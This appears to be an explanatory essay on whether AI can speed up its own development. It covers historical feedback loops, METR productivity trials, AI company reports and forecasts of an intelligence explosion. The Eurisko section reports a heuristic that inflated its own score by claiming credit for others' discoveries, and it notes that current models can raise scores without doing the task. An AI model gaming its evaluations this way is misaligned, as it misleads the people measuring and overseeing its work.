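If handling text took up a fifth of the Engelbart group's time, even perfect tools for it could make the group only 25 percent faster. Each new tool would help the team finish the next one sooner, but would save less time than the last. To keep speeding up, a team needs tools that help with new parts of the job. Raising the share of the work that tools help with from 80 to 96 percent raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 25 times, far more than another tenfold improvement in the already fast part would add.

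Several readers thought Yudkowsky underrated the tools. One doubted that modern computers make an office worker only 10 percent more productive than 1950 equipment did, especially at creating better computer tools. Another argued that Engelbart more or less succeeded, since nobody could design a modern processor without the computers, software and networks that grew out of work like his. This is a good point, but the benefits went to the whole computer industry over half a century. Others could copy the mouse once they saw it, as Hanson would expect.

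Engelbart's users also had to learn each new tool. His group expected people to type on a one-handed keyboard by pressing its few keys in combinations, and almost nobody was willing to learn it. A small research group can also fail for lack of money or business skill, so this group's failure is only modest evidence against tool loops in general.

### A program that changed its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a feedback loop that involved much less human work. His program Eurisko, developed at Stanford from the late 1970s, searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if something is useful, look at its extreme cases". It stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a heuristic could change other heuristics or even itself. The feedback thus reached what Yudkowsky calls the meta level.

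Eurisko's greatest success was in a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. In 1981 it won a national tournament with an unusual fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat helped by removing bad ideas from its results, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why this kind of program tends to stop making useful discoveries. An earlier program of Lenat's had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. A mathematical definition took only a few lines, so a small change often produced another sensible definition. Heuristics took far more code, and most small changes to them produced nonsense. If one change in ten to a definition is useful but only one in ten thousand to a heuristic, the program must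 test a thousand times as many changes to improve its own methods. Lenat made useful changes more common by inventing a better notation for heuristics, but Eurisko could not invent the next one itself.

Eurisko also did not always measure its own improvements correctly. Each heuristic had a score that rose when it helped discover something valuable. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good. He had to put the scoring code where heuristics could not change it.

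Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko's improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. If each one leads on average to 0.8 more, a hundred initial improvements produce five hundred in total, including the first hundred, and then the process stops. He didn't find this surprising, because Eurisko made its changes either blindly or by following simple rules. That seems right, so Eurisko's failure is weak evidence about programs that understand code well. Lenat concluded that Eurisko lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Today's language models have far more of this knowledge and can usually make a sensible change to a program. But, as with Eurisko, they can still find ways to raise a score without doing the task.

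### Compilers that compile themselves

As Yudkowsky pointed out, a compiler can speed itself up only once, even though compiling its own source code needs no human judgement. Suppose programmers add an optimization that makes compiled programs run 30 percent faster. They compile the compiler's new source code with the old compiler and get a compiler that produces faster programs but is still slow itself. They then use it to compile the same source code again, and get a compiler that produces the same faster programs and also runs 30 percent faster.

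A third round changes nothing, because the last two compilers follow the same rules for turning source code into machine code and so produce identical results. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They build it three times in a row, and if the second and third versions differ, they know something has gone wrong.

A compiler that optimizes its own code runs faster, but the loop stops there because the extra speed doesn't produce new optimizations. If compiler writers spend 5 percent of their time waiting for programs to compile, a 30 percent faster compiler saves them only about 1 percent of their working time. Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, estimated half-jokingly in 1998 that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, which is a gain of about 4 percent a year.

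### AI that improves the training of AI

AI could in principle do better than a compiler, because it can suggest new ideas. It has been contributing to AI development in small ways for about a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several examples, including AI finding better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the algorithms it improves include some used to train the models it runs on.

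DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5 percent of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about that much.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is the economist Tom Cunningham, calls the result of such a partial loop a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's cost to a tenth makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and further cuts can't make it more than twice as efficient. A spurt can also end because the improvable part is close to its limit. For example, if a routine already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, programmers can at most double its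 efficiency.

According to the paper, AI is likely to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Progress could then accelerate in narrow skills that help with AI research, while judgement and other abilities that matter in the rest of the economy improve at the old rate. A narrow system might still discover a method that improves all of these abilities, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

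### How much faster programmers work

Most AI research involves programming, so studies of programmers give some idea of the speed-up so far. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

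A later study, METR (2026), found signs of a speed-up with newer tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both results are consistent with no effect.

The true gain was probably larger. A progress report from METR (2026) says that some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's time, but if the developer withholds the tasks where it helps, the trial will show no saving. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which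 made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, though it believes that newer models make developers materially faster.

The first trial is still a reason to be wary of surveys, because developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times, according to the document that accompanied its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both figures may be much too high, though the tools had improved a great deal since early 2025.

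### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023 to using agents that write entire files by themselves. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company first released its coding agent, and that each person produces about eight times as much code.

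Writing 80 percent of the code is very different from doing 80 percent of the research. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. To reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, programming would have to take up about 86 percent of their time, unless AI also sped up the rest of their work. Longer or less useful code could also explain some of the eightfold increase.

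Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI directs. Using its own models to make the ratings, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out in a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion that the figures include no case of AI completing a research task entirely on its own (Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

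Naam finds a similar limit in OpenAI's records. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they reached 80 percent success on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, with little improvement by July. But on METR's standard programming tasks, Mythos Preview reached 80 percent success on those that would take a person about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap suggests that scores on well-defined test problems exaggerate how much real research AI can do alone.

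Small failure rates add up over a long project. If each short task succeeds 86 percent of the time and failures are independent, ten in a row succeed only about 22 percent of the time. But if the AI notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, its success rate rises to 98.6 percent on each task and about 87 percent on ten in a row. A modest improvement in checking its own work could therefore greatly extend what it can do without people. The present 15-minute figure may be a poor guide to next year's.

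A chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, shows that the typical OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures spending on AI rather than research results, so the researchers may have discovered much more, or they may have run many agents on ideas of little value.

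### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much a better model would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score using Ho and colleagues' method. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has historically added 6.5 points, so one point corresponds to about 15 percent more compute, continuously compounded. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so the paper also counts a 15 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency as one point.

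The paper's rough estimate of r is 1. At that value, each 15 percent gain in efficiency makes further progress harder, so researchers need 15 percent more effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. A model that is one point better must therefore add at least 15 percent to the company's research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to it made research 15 percent more productive.

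The economists estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 percent to their productivity. That is below the threshold, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

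The table shows how much stronger the loop would need to be under less generous assumptions.

| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | Added research effort per point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 4 times, but people's work is only a third of the research input | 2.9% | 5.3 |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 7.3 |

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The last two rows are within that range. Much of the apparent disagreement with Cunningham's paper could therefore come from different levels of trust in the claimed fourfold gain.

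The conclusion is also sensitive to r. If algorithms improved sixfold a year while research effort tripled, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 9 percent, almost exactly the paper's estimate of the present gain. That estimate is an average over 16 points, and the economists expect that recent models have helped more than earlier ones. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each would have added 15 percent. So the calculation is fair evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it can't show that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

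Two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, stress this uncertainty in a note that METR (2026) published. They list many reasons why an acceleration could fade, such as a shortage of data or experimental compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If the loop were already strong, AI capability should be growing faster than before. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024. The same speedup appears in the index, where Epoch AI puts it at about 90 percent. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing 40 percent faster that October. But both speedups came before Anthropic released its coding agent, when few researchers could have been getting much help from AI.

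Reasoning models still seem a better explanation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit three of its four measures. On those three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering at about the same time, so the analysis can't separate these causes.

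Since then the index has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year in Epoch's data up to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. According to Naam, Epoch's rule of thumb is that every five points correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete, so even the steady rate means a doubling about every four months.

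A steady rise in the index is weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it looks, because much of the rise comes from compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which by the earlier conversion adds 9 to 10 points a year and leaves only 4 or 5 for better algorithms. If AI suddenly doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, the index would rise by about 18 or 19 points a year instead of 14. After six months, the best model would be about two points higher than otherwise. Epoch's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could be confident that a two-point difference was real. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible.

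Some observers thought they saw an acceleration in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, which had much stronger hacking abilities, two months after that. Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have achieved it with an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not sustain.

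METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and reached a more definite conclusion. A later Noahpinion essay, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes its report. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop matters in practice, but it depends on an index that Anthropic built for its own use and on data that other researchers can't check.

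The journalist Leighton Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace of progress could now be twice what it was in 2024 and 2025. But the company's own September 2026 assessment found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. Both can be true. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7, which is less than a twofold speed-up. This would still be a large effect for a tool that barely helped two years earlier, but it doesn't mean progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

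### Forecasts of a stronger loop

Several people at the leading companies expect the loop to become much stronger soon. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because one model could help generate training data for the next. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI that could build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. These people know unpublished results, but their companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts.

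Outside forecasters were more doubtful when last asked a similar question. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave 8 percent. Their answers don't directly contradict Clark's, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress. Both groups also answered in August 2025, before most of the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI existed.

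*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who makes a more detailed case for a strong loop. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He also calculates that one automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, since AI already works about ten times as fast and never has to stop.

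The comparison with mathematics is strongest for small, well-defined research problems. Charles Foster of METR said of a test of AI research skills in 2025 that its tasks were self-contained and easy to check, and that there was a big gap between them and real AI research. Waiting for experiments would also limit the gain. If waiting takes a tenth of a project's time and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the project finishes only about eight and a half times as fast.

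The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. In a post that the same essay summarises, they agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further step has required more research spending. They conclude from an economic model that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this alone would not prevent an acceleration, but the published figures are not yet good enough to show whether AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty.
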